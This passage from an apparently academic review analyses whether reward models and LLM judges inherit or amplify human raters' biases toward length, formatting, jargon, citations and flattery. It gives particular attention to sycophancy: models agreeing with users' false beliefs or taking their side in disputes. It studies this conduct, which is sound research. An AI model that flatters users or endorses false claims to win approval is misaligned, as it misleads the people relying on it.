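Another limitation of miscalibration is that it counts every disagreement, whatever the reason. A model might choose the vague answer because it favors broad overviews, or because it failed to detect that the specific answer was more informative. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate judging errors from biases by starting with pairs that a judge gets right and checking whether it still gets them right after a cue is added. They found biases in both model judges and reward models, including length, sycophancy and a preference for specific-sounding details. This test isolates a bias better than miscalibration does, but it can't show whether people would have changed their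 minds too. The starting pairs came from a large human-annotated collection, but only a model checked whether the altered pairs still had the same correct answer.

### Why the average correlations don't show amplification

Bharadwaj and colleagues' main result is that the correlation between a response having a cue and being preferred, averaged over the five cues, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. They say this may mean models rely too heavily on superficial cues, and suggest that models amplify subtle patterns in their training data.

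The correlations are easier to understand as skews. When every pair contains one answer with the cue and one without, the correlation is 2 × skew − 1. The human skew of 34% for length therefore becomes −0.33, and the 21% for jargon becomes −0.58. A correlation of −0.12 corresponds to choosing the answer with the cue 44% of the time, and +0.36 to choosing it 68% of the time.

On average, people slightly disfavor the cues, while the model favors them. The averages therefore don't show the model amplifying a human bias.

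The human average also combines preferences that have little in common: people strongly like lists, clearly dislike padding, jargon and vagueness, and split evenly on flattery. None of the five cues, taken individually, clearly shows amplification. The reward models match people on lists, lean toward padding and vagueness, which people dislike, and lack people's dislike of jargon. They show no extra preference for flattery, while the model judges strongly prefer it and people as a group don't.

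The other sense of amplification, in which a model exaggerates a pattern in its training data, needs a comparison with that data.

### What the training data favored

In the sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had the cue, lists won 65.5% of the time and jargon won 54.4%. The reward models also chose lists in most of the controlled pairs, which fits with learning that preference from the labels. Jargon fits less well. The labels lean slightly towards it, but the reward models' skew was 48%, so there is no sign that they amplified the lean. The lean might also be sampling error. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points either way, as large as the lean.

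For length, flattery and vagueness, the correlations in the training data were about the same as those for people on the controlled pairs. The correlations for length and vagueness were negative, meaning that longer and vaguer answers tended to lose, yet the reward models trained on this data preferred them. The reward models therefore didn't acquire these preferences simply because longer or vaguer answers won more often in the training data.

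The labels could still be responsible indirectly. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* analyzes mathematically how training on preferences leads models to rely on irrelevant features, and identifies two channels. In the first, the feature is more common in winning answers. In the second, the feature is correlated with something that does make answers better. For example, suppose that many of the losing answers in a collection are long and wrong, but that when both answers are correct, the longer one usually wins. Long answers could lose more often than they win overall, and a reward model could still learn to favor length when correctness is equal. It would then choose the longer answer in controlled pairs, where correctness is roughly equal.

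### Who made the labels

Models chose the preferred response in most of the Skywork collection's pairs, so these biases aren't simply human preferences. The way each part was made further weakens the case for inheritance. The version used to train these four reward models has about 77,000 pairs, slightly fewer than the original, because Liu and colleagues removed about 5,000 whose questions overlapped with a popular benchmark.

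The reward model ArmoRM chose the winners in about 71% of the remaining pairs. A Llama model wrote five answers to each question, and ArmoRM's highest- and lowest-scored answers became the winner and the loser. Half of the questions were math problems and another 14% were about coding, so a preference for lists in this portion may partly reflect how models write correct solutions in steps. Liu and colleagues also suspected that ArmoRM had a bias of its own, since it often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They adjusted its scores by hand to compensate.

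Another 11% of the pairs come from OffsetBias, a dataset that Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) designed to counteract judges' biases. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote losing answers that were polished but off topic or wrong, and the researchers discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right. The biases they hoped to offset included preferences for length and for specific details, including complex terminology. These pairs reflect what the researchers wanted judges to learn rather than what any sample of people preferred.

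People annotated only part of the rest, although Liu and colleagues list them as the annotators of all of it. Nearly half of those pairs come from the training portion of the safety dataset WildGuard, where GPT-4 labeled the model-written answers (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*). Human annotators checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on between 82% and 95% of them, depending on the question. People labeled all of the separate test set, but it isn't in the Skywork collection.

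People rated the answers' helpfulness in the remaining 9% of pairs, which come from a dataset called HelpSteer2. A random sample of 2,500 pairs would contain around 235 of these, and only some of them would have a list in just one answer. The 65.5% figure therefore mostly measures what ArmoRM preferred.

### Human preferences at second hand

ArmoRM learned some of its preferences from people. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict ratings on 19 scales, such as honesty, correctness and code readability, and then to weight the scales according to the question. The largest source, UltraFeedback, supplied 240,000 examples rated by GPT-4, and another, HelpSteer, supplied 35,000 examples rated by about 200 people in the United States. A human preference could therefore have passed from raters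 to ArmoRM, either directly or through GPT-4, and then into the Skywork labels and the four reward models. At every step, a model could also have added a preference that the raters didn't have.

We know that one preference changed on the way, because the developers changed it deliberately. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of their scales were strongly correlated with verbosity, and corrected each one with a penalty:

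corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each scale so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The model that labeled most of the Skywork collection was therefore built not to reward length itself. This fits the finding that longer answers didn't win more often in the training data, and it makes the labels an even less likely source of the reward models' preference for padding.

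A more likely source is the models the developers started from. Liu and colleagues built the two Skywork reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which Meta and Google had already tuned and which may already have favored long answers. Park and colleagues similarly assume that judges' biases in general originate in pretraining and instruction tuning. Nobody has tested this for the four reward models, though. A test would have to measure the chat models' preference for length before they were trained on any Skywork labels.

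Of the five cues, lists remain the best candidate for an inherited bias. People like them, the labels favor them, and the reward models choose them about as often as people do. Counting how often lists win in the HelpSteer2 pairs alone would help test whether the reward models learned this preference from human raters. If lists win about 65% of the time there too, the preference can't come only from ArmoRM. If they win about half the time, the reward models probably learned it from ArmoRM. This check may be harder on newer data, such as the 40 million preference pairs described in *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, which people and models labeled together.

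The three model judges' strong preference for flattery can't be traced in the same way, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the preference data behind these models.

### Changing the labels

To see whether different labels would change the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which GPT-4o had added the cue to the losing answer. They used 500 to 1,000 examples per cue, far fewer than the original 77,000.

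Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the human and model skews halved, from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The changes for individual cues, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Cue | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15 | −3 |
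| Lists | −10 | +5 |
| Jargon | −26 | −17 |
| Flattery | −8 | +4 |
| Vagueness | −30 | −23 |

After the training, the reward models chose responses with each cue less often, although the changes for lists and flattery are within the margin of error. Their disagreement with people clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models moved much closer to the rate at which people chose longer responses, but their disagreement with the majority barely changed, as we would expect if the majority verdicts on individual pairs were largely due to chance.

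These results show that a relatively small number of labels can shift a reward model's preferences, but they don't show where those preferences came from. The training pushed the reward models away from each cue regardless of what people thought of it. Before training, for example, the models chose lists about as often as people did. Afterwards they chose them about ten points less often, so the intended correction created a gap between the models and people.

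## Length, formatting and citations in naturally occurring answer pairs

In the controlled pairs, GPT-4o padded the longer answers. Real answers are often longer because they cover more, so a judge's response to padding may not reliably predict its response to ordinary length. Researchers can instead take unaltered pairs that people have already judged, have models judge them too, and use regression to estimate how much each feature affects human and model judgments. They can use thousands of pairs this way instead of 100 per cue, but nobody has controlled what else differs between the two answers.

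### Features that occur together

The usual regression adds one weight per feature to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + w₁ × (length A − length B) + w₂ × (bold A − bold B) + …)

The strength terms account for the general popularity of the chatbot that wrote each answer. Researchers usually rescale each difference so that its weight measures the effect of one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between two answers in the data.

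Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted this kind of model to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They tested no model judges, but their results show how the method behaves. Each figure is the increase in the odds of winning per standard deviation, and the last column uses slightly fewer votes:

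| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27% | +19% | +11% |
| Headings | +22% | +9% | +7% |
| Lists | +17% | +7% | +2% |

An 11% increase in the odds turns a 50% chance of winning into about 53%. The estimates shrink because the features occur together. An answer with headings also tends to be longer and to have lists and bold type. For lists, the remaining 2% is within the margin of error. These votes can't separate the effect of lists from the effects of the features that come with them, so French voters may still care about lists. People clearly liked lists in the controlled pairs, although GPT-4o may have added some bold type or headings when it made an answer more list-like.

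Regression can also adjust only for measured features. In the full model, a longer answer had 8% higher odds of winning, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that it may have been more complete. Suppose voters care only about how many correct points an answer makes, and each point takes 50 words. Length will then predict the votes even if no voter notices it. Well-made controlled pairs rule this out because the extra words add no points.

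Comparing people with models on the same pairs removes part of the problem, because any link between length and completeness is the same for both. But the comparison still assumes that people and models are equally good at detecting completeness. A model that often misses it will get a lower weight for length than people do, even if length itself influences neither.

Other evidence also suggests that people favor longer answers in ordinary use. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings, after adjusting for the question, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. Weights estimated from the first turn of each conversation correctly predicted people's choices in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs from later turns, slightly better than chance. Because both answers in each of these later pairs came from the same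 model, the result can't be explained by better models writing longer answers.

### The Bridge model

The regression that Maia Polo and colleagues built, called Bridge, estimates the differences between people and a judge directly. It assumes that people have an underlying score for each answer (or for the difference between two answers), which nobody observes, and that the judge's score depends on it:

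judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature 1 + γ₂ × feature 2 + …

β measures how strongly the judge's score follows the human one. Each γ measures how much a feature shifts the judge's score when the human score stays the same. If every γ is zero, the features tell us nothing about where the judge departs from people.

Fitting the model takes three steps. The researchers first obtain the judge's probability for each verdict. They then convert these probabilities into a single score, which for a choice between two options is just the log-odds. Finally, they find the values of β and γ that best predict the human votes from the judge's score and the features. This works because the equation can be turned round:

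human score = (judge's score − γ₁ × feature 1 − γ₂ × feature 2 − …) / β

A negative γ for length means that the judge gives longer answers less credit than people do, though it can still favor them. If β is 1, people's score favors the longer answer by 0.8, and γ is −0.5, the judge's score still favors the longer answer by 0.3. γ also doesn't show whether the judge or people are in error, since people may be giving length too much credit.

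Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena and six judges. They started with 47 features, such as word count, sentiment and a model's rating of creativity, and merged those that were strongly correlated, which left 37. Only three differed significantly between people and judges after correction for the number of tests:

| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold type |
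|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

Suppose people consider two answers equally good, but one is a standard deviation longer. Ignoring ties, GPT-4.1 would choose the longer one about 37% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano about 11%.

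In BigGen Bench, the second dataset, people and judges scored single answers from 1 to 5 using a detailed rubric. All six judges again gave less credit for length than people did (−0.39 to −0.83), and they also gave less for a positive tone (−0.12 to −0.31). Four of them gave significantly more credit than people did for blocks of code. Judges and people did not differ significantly on bold type in this dataset or on lists in either dataset, which fits with their agreement on lists in the controlled pairs.

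The length result contradicts the common view that judges overrate long answers. The prompt can explain only part of it. On Chatbot Arena, the three open judges were told to consider whether an answer was concise, but the GPT judges' instructions didn't mention it. GPT-4 Turbo also had a negative γ, although the developers of one popular leaderboard had corrected for its supposed preference for long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that earlier work reached a different conclusion because it compared chatbots' average results rather than individual answers.

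### An imperfect judge can look biased against length

Another explanation is that the equation has no error term, so the judge's score is an exact function of the human score and the listed features. Real judges also respond to other factors and sometimes misjudge quality.

To see why this matters, suppose that people's score is the difference in quality plus 0.5 for each standard deviation of extra length. The judge's score is the same as people's plus a random error, which varies as much as quality does. This judge likes length exactly as much as people do. But because half of what looks like quality in its score is error, the best prediction of people's score is:

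human score = 0.5 × judge's score + 0.25 × length

Halving the judge's score halves the error, but it also halves the credit for length, so the regression must add back the missing 0.25. In Bridge's terms, β is 2 and γ is −0.5. The judge therefore appears to undervalue length, even though it has the same preference as people.

Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the estimates are unreliable if the model's assumptions are wrong. They ran simulations in which the link between the two scores was curved, but they didn't add random error to the link.

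The results suggest this might be happening. In every row of the table, the figure for length is about 1.5 to 1.7 times the figure for creativity. Maia Polo and colleagues take the similarity between judges as a sign that the judges inherited common biases from similar training. But all six regressions also use the same human votes. If people like long, creative answers and each judge is an imperfect guide to quality, every judge will appear to undervalue length and creativity in similar proportions, whatever its training. Weaker judges will also appear to differ more from people, and GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the GPT models, does have the largest gaps for both traits.

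The result for bold type is harder to explain this way. Other things being equal, a judge that shared people's preferences would get a positive γ only if people disliked bold type. The French voters liked it, though they may differ from the users of Chatbot Arena. It is therefore more likely that these judges really favor bold type more than people do.

One of the paper's checks shows how hard it is to attribute a preference to the right feature. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini's normal scores in place of human ones, then told the same model to mark down answers with headings. The estimated γ was −1.0 for headings but −3.1 for lists. The model may have marked down lists as well, or the regression may not have separated the two effects.

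### How people and models respond to citations

Fitting one regression to the human votes and another to each judge's verdicts avoids the missing-error problem. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, by Yu Hou and three co-authors, does this for answers to scientific questions. Its larger dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs of answers from 23 models, judged by 102 researchers. Its smaller one, ResearchQA, has 169 pairs judged by people who have PhDs or are studying for them. Four open models judged all the pairs in both orders: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, the only one trained specifically as a judge.

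The study separates the number of citations from their variety. Variety is the entropy of the sources:

variety = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a variety of 2. An answer that cites one paper five times and three others once each has more citations, but its variety is only about 1.5.

The regressions also include the age of the citations, the length of the answer, and how much of its content is missing from the other answer. On SciArena, a difference of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning by this many percentage points (brackets mark estimates that could be zero):

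| | More variety | More citations | Longer | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

People and models all preferred varied citations, and the effect was about three to four times as large in the models. The effect of unique content was also about two to four times as large. We would expect models to show larger effects in general, because human verdicts are noisy and models always give their likelier verdict. So there is little evidence that models amplify the preference for varied citations in particular.

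Noise can't explain the results for length or number of citations. Llama, Gemma and Qwen clearly favored longer answers, and people did not. People chose answers with many citations less often, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference and Skywork avoided such answers much more strongly than people did.

Human raters could open the cited papers, while the models saw only the citations in the answer. Each extra citation gave a rater one more chance to find a source that didn't support the claim, which might explain why people disliked long strings of citations. A fairer comparison would give the models the papers or hide them from the raters.

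### When the human preference changes with the dataset

On ResearchQA, people strongly preferred longer answers. A length difference of one standard deviation raised the longer answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points among people, compared with 9.1 for Llama, 11.2 for Gemma and 5.9 for Qwen. Skywork again showed no clear preference. The same three judges therefore appeared to overvalue length in the other dataset and undervalue it in this one, mainly because people's preference for length differed between the two.

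Hou and colleagues suggest that the raters, the way votes were collected and the answers themselves may all have contributed. The answers could matter a lot. The same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote every pair in ResearchQA, and the regression doesn't adjust for which model wrote which answer. If one model tended to write longer answers that people also liked for other reasons, the regression would attribute that preference to length. The SciArena regressions do adjust for which model wrote each answer, so their estimates for length are more trustworthy.

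Models also no longer preferred variety more strongly than people did. The preference was 11.7 points for people and between 4 and 9 for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with wide margins of error. People still preferred fewer citations, by 6.5 points, but none of the models clearly preferred more or fewer.

People also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, for example by citing a source number that wasn't on it. An answer lost 10.1 points with people for each increase of one standard deviation in such mismatches, but there was no clear effect with any of the models. The mismatch is visible in the answer itself, so the models' lack of access to the papers can't explain this. Apparently they either didn't check for mismatches or didn't penalize them.

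In a separate experiment, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the text alone. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones, or scrambling the words in the titles, made all four models choose the altered answer less often, by between 6 and 20 points. Swapping the web addresses between references had a much smaller effect. Oddly, years in the future had less effect than plausible but wrong years in the past. The researchers didn't show people the altered lists, so there is no human baseline.

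This experiment also shows that a regression on natural pairs can't estimate how judges would respond to something that rarely occurs in the data. The age of the citations had no clear effect on any judge on SciArena, but changing the years on ResearchQA did. Most papers cited in SciArena were recent, and presumably few had obviously wrong dates.

Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their SciArena verdicts. Training may work better. The Skywork judge was built on Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the Llama judge, and it showed no preference for length in either dataset. Its extra training may have removed that preference. This would fit the finding that a few hundred corrective examples can shift a reward model's preferences, but nobody measured this model before and after the training.

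None of these studies examined the preference data used to train the judges, so they can't show that the judges inherited a preference they share with human raters, but they can provide evidence against it. If Gemma and Qwen had simply reproduced the preferences of raters like those in SciArena, they should have judged answers with long strings of citations less favorably, and length should not have affected their judgments.

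### A small check on markdown

The Bridge results suggest that judges favor bold type more than people do. Soumik's 30 pairs of markdown and plain prose gave similar results. People chose markdown 57% of the time, and four of the five judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

The human data in this comparison are very weak. The two annotators were Soumik and a volunteer. One chose markdown in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what guessing would produce. A third annotator, also a volunteer, picked the first answer all 30 times and was excluded.

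The treatment of ties also affects the gaps. The judges could declare a tie, but the two annotators never did. Llama 3.3 70B chose markdown in 73% of pairs and prose in 3%, so it must have called most of the others ties. Excluding ties, it chose markdown about 96% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o chose markdown 57% of the time, the same as the human rate.

The judges' preference also depended on the subject. Across the full set of 50 pairs, each shown in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for math questions and had no overall preference for creative writing. Headings and lists may well make a calculation easier to follow, and people might show the same pattern, but 30 pairs and two annotators are too few to tell.

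### Looking for differences that nobody listed

A regression can only detect biases that researchers thought to measure. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) instead used an algorithm to find the features. They took 27,734 answer pairs that people had judged, excluding questions with a single correct answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge them too. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then broke these differences down into 32 recurring patterns. GPT-5.1 described each pattern after seeing five extreme examples, and a second model checked each description on 100 others, with 18 descriptions passing.

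For each pattern, the researchers estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of winning after adjusting for length. All three judges favored answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that emphasized flexibility and uncertainty. People slightly preferred the second kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also more favorable than people to answers that refused a sensitive request. Each judge agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with the other judges on about 82%. This suggests that the judges share some preferences that people lack, although noise in the human votes would also lower the judges' agreement with people.

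Wedgwood and colleagues looked at advice from Reddit, using users' votes as the human preference. On questions about academic life, people seemed to prefer short, informal comments and GPT-5.1 longer, more formal ones. These results need checking, because GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit users only about 30% of the time, while random verdicts would agree 50% of the time. Its preferences may really differ this much from the users', but accidentally reversed labels would produce the same figure. Reversed labels would also explain why users of a legal advice forum appeared to like automated replies pointing them to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored them.

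*Auditing the Judge*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines natural and controlled pairs in a method called HUB-J. The method searches cases where a judge and people disagree for features that might explain the disagreement. It then edits one of those features in answers where they agree, and uses the shift in the judge's decision to measure the strength of the bias. A regression subtracts the estimated effect from later verdicts. The method found known and new biases, and the correction reduced the number of verdicts that a bias had flipped.

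The edits address the main weakness of natural pairs because the researchers choose what changes. But people judged only the original answers, so the method, like Zhou and colleagues' test, has no human baseline for the edits. Because the search begins with disagreements, it will also tend to miss any bias that people and the judge share equally, as they would if the judge had inherited it faithfully.

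## Agreement with the user

The most direct arguments for inheritance concern sycophancy, a model's agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. The reasoning is that people like being agreed with, so raters choose answers that agree with them, and models trained on those choices learn to agree too. On the controlled pairs, neither people nor reward models preferred the flattering answers overall, though model judges did. But that flattery was mild and wasn't meant to change the content, whereas an answer that endorses a false belief is wrong, which gives raters a reason to reject it.

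### What raters rewarded in Anthropic's data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the preference in human labels. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the human choice:

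P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁ × φ₁ + α₂ × φ₂ + …)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is the weight of that feature in the raters' choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data correctly predicted about 72%.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also favored truthful answers. Even the strongest feature raised the chance that raters would choose an answer from 50% to only about 56%. The regression is designed to shrink its weights toward zero, so the real effects may be somewhat larger.

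Users are often right, and raters should prefer an answer that matches a correct belief. The regression adjusts for this only through GPT-4's judgment of which answer was more truthful. If raters chose an answer that agreed with the user because they noticed it was correct, and GPT-4 missed this, their choice would look like a preference for agreement.

### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

Sharma and colleagues then tested people and a reward model on 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. About half of the misconceptions came from a podcast on health myths and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common mistakes. GPT-4 suggested the rest. One answer agreed persuasively with the user. The other corrected the user, either without details or with an explanation of the mistake.

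The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. But a bare correction is a poor answer, and a reward model that gives higher scores to explanations would often reject it even if it agreed with the user. The agreeing answer usually lost to the helpful correction, though its share of wins rose to 45% for the hardest misconceptions.

Crowdworkers judged only the second comparison, with five per pair. They too tended to prefer the helpful correction and did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

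For each misconception, the researchers had a model write 4,096 agreeing answers and kept the one that scored highest with the reward model used in that model's training. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4,096 is about 3.6 standard deviations above average. The helpful corrections were not selected this way. The 45% figure therefore comes from comparisons with an exceptionally persuasive wrong answer, and the rate in ordinary pairs could be much lower.

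The test also doesn't isolate agreement. Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so the hardest items were those a closely related model got wrong or was uncertain about. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions, as far as anyone knew, and they couldn't look anything up. They may have chosen the wrong answer because it convinced them, not because they liked being agreed with. A cleaner design would show raters the same two answers twice, once after a user states the false belief and once after a user asks a neutral question. Only the difference in how often raters chose the wrong answer would count as sycophancy.

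There is some evidence that the reward model could recognize some of the false answers it rewarded. The researchers used it to pick the best of many drafts, with and without a short exchange added before each conversation. In that exchange, the user asked for truthful answers. This addition alone led the reward model to pick fewer sycophantic drafts.

### Agreement that the user deserves

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They studied HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers.

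The grader is a language model. It first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then places the answer on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). An answer counts as *inappropriate agreement* if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. For example, one user planned to ruin a landlord's ratings by posting from several accounts. An answer could sympathize about the mold in the user's home, but going along with the plan would be inappropriate agreement.

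The grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 answers. In all 24 disagreements, it found inappropriate agreement where the majority didn't, so its counts are probably somewhat high.

For each pair, the researchers checked whether the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other one:

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
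| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. The gap also varied with the type of claim. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment, but these raters may have been rewarding correct answers. When only inappropriate agreement counted, the gaps shrank to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points, respectively. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data encourages flattery, if at all, only for particular kinds of claims, users and instructions.

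The small gaps partly reflect the number of ties, though. If both answers agree inappropriately, or neither does, the pair says nothing about whether raters like inappropriate agreement, and a reward model can't learn a preference for it from that pair. Leaving out the ties gives the share of informative pairs in which people chose the answer with each feature:

| Dataset | More agreeable | Inappropriate agreement | Inappropriate challenge |
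|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 50% | 39% |

In HH-RLHF, people favored inappropriate agreement almost as strongly as agreement in general. The preference was slightly weaker in Chatbot Arena and absent in Community Alignment. These rates aren't adjusted for length or any other difference between the answers, so the agreeable answers may have won partly for other reasons. But the HH-RLHF rates are further from 50% than the strongest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression on the same dataset.

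The last column suggests another way raters may teach sycophancy. People disliked answers that challenged a claim without good reason, especially in Chatbot Arena, where the voter was usually the person being challenged. That preference is sensible, but a reward model that can't distinguish wrong corrections from right ones could learn from it to avoid all corrections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favor agreement in general.

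Chatbot Arena also has an exception to the pattern of appropriate agreement. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 points, a larger margin than any the researchers report for valid claims. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas HH-RLHF's instructions asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests. People may be more forgiving of an answer that takes their side in a dispute. When users made invalid claims but seemed to welcome feedback, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points.

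All of these figures depend on a model's judgment of which answer was more agreeable. When two other models regraded the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs, the results still showed that people favored the more agreeable answer overall. However, any two of the three models gave the same grade (one answer more agreeable, or both equal) on only 54% to 61% of individual pairs. Random grading errors pull the measured preference toward 50%, so the true preferences could be stronger than those in the table.

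### Liking the tone or liking the verdict

An answer can please the user through its wording or its conclusion. For example, "I can see why you were upset, but you were in the wrong" pleases only through its wording.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, offer a hint about which kinds of agreement raters reward. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's *face*, a sociological term for the self-image a person wants others to accept. They compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, such as hedges and gentle suggestions, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it. The differences were thus in wording rather than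 substance. However, not all of the labels come from humans. For example, GPT-4 rated the answers to the 99 requests from UltraFeedback.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, again reports that preference data rewards social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small. *ELEPHANT* also compares models with people who write advice. Across 11 models, 72% of answers to general advice questions validated the user's emotions, compared with 22% of human answers. Models can't have reached that rate just by copying such advice. People may reward this tone when they rate answers, even though they seldom use it when they write advice.

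Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested the liking for tone directly. Their 100 items came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Every answer said they were, and half of the answers were human comments while half came from models. A model then rewrote each answer to be more *receptive*, which meant acknowledging the other person's view, hedging claims and stressing points of agreement. The rewriting kept the verdict and changed the average length by fewer than seven words. Two hundred Prolific participants each compared five pairs.

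Participants rated the receptive versions of the human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to these versions, and said they would rather take their own problems to whoever wrote them. Sympathy for the person asking doesn't explain this preference, because the difference was larger, at 1.66 points, among participants who agreed the person was in the wrong.

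For answers originally written by models, the receptive versions gained only 0.13 points. Isley and colleagues note that these answers were already receptive and so had less to gain, but the rewriting raised measured receptiveness by similar amounts in both groups, by 2.7 standard deviations for human comments and 2.2 for model answers. Part of the 1.50-point gain for human comments may have come from turning Reddit comments into fluent model prose, and the researchers acknowledge that the versions may differ in fluency.

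The experiment also casts doubt on what social sycophancy scores measure. In a larger set of human comments, receptive rewriting preserved the verdict 97.9% of the time but sharply raised scores that combined three of ELEPHANT's measures with a measure of positivity. An answer that plainly tells users they were wrong can therefore score as more sycophantic just because it is kind. If raters prefer such answers, training on their labels will raise the scores without necessarily making the model's answers less honest.

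People also seem to like favorable verdicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by some of the ELEPHANT researchers, had participants discuss interpersonal conflicts with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants rated the sycophantic model's responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. Those who used it were also less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, so the two models differed in substance, and they may also have differed in tone. Isley and colleagues' experiment lacks a counterpart that keeps the tone fixed and changes only the verdict.

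### From labels to reward to verdicts

As with long answers, training on a reward can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong one. Shapira and colleagues show that the size of the increase also depends on how often the model agreed with false beliefs before training. Suppose a reward model learns HH-RLHF's 59% preference for the more agreeable answer, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36, and applies it to false beliefs too. At a training strength of β = 5, a model that agreed with a false belief half the time would then agree 86% of the time, while a model that reliably gave the correct facts and agreed only 1% of the time would agree about 6% of the time.

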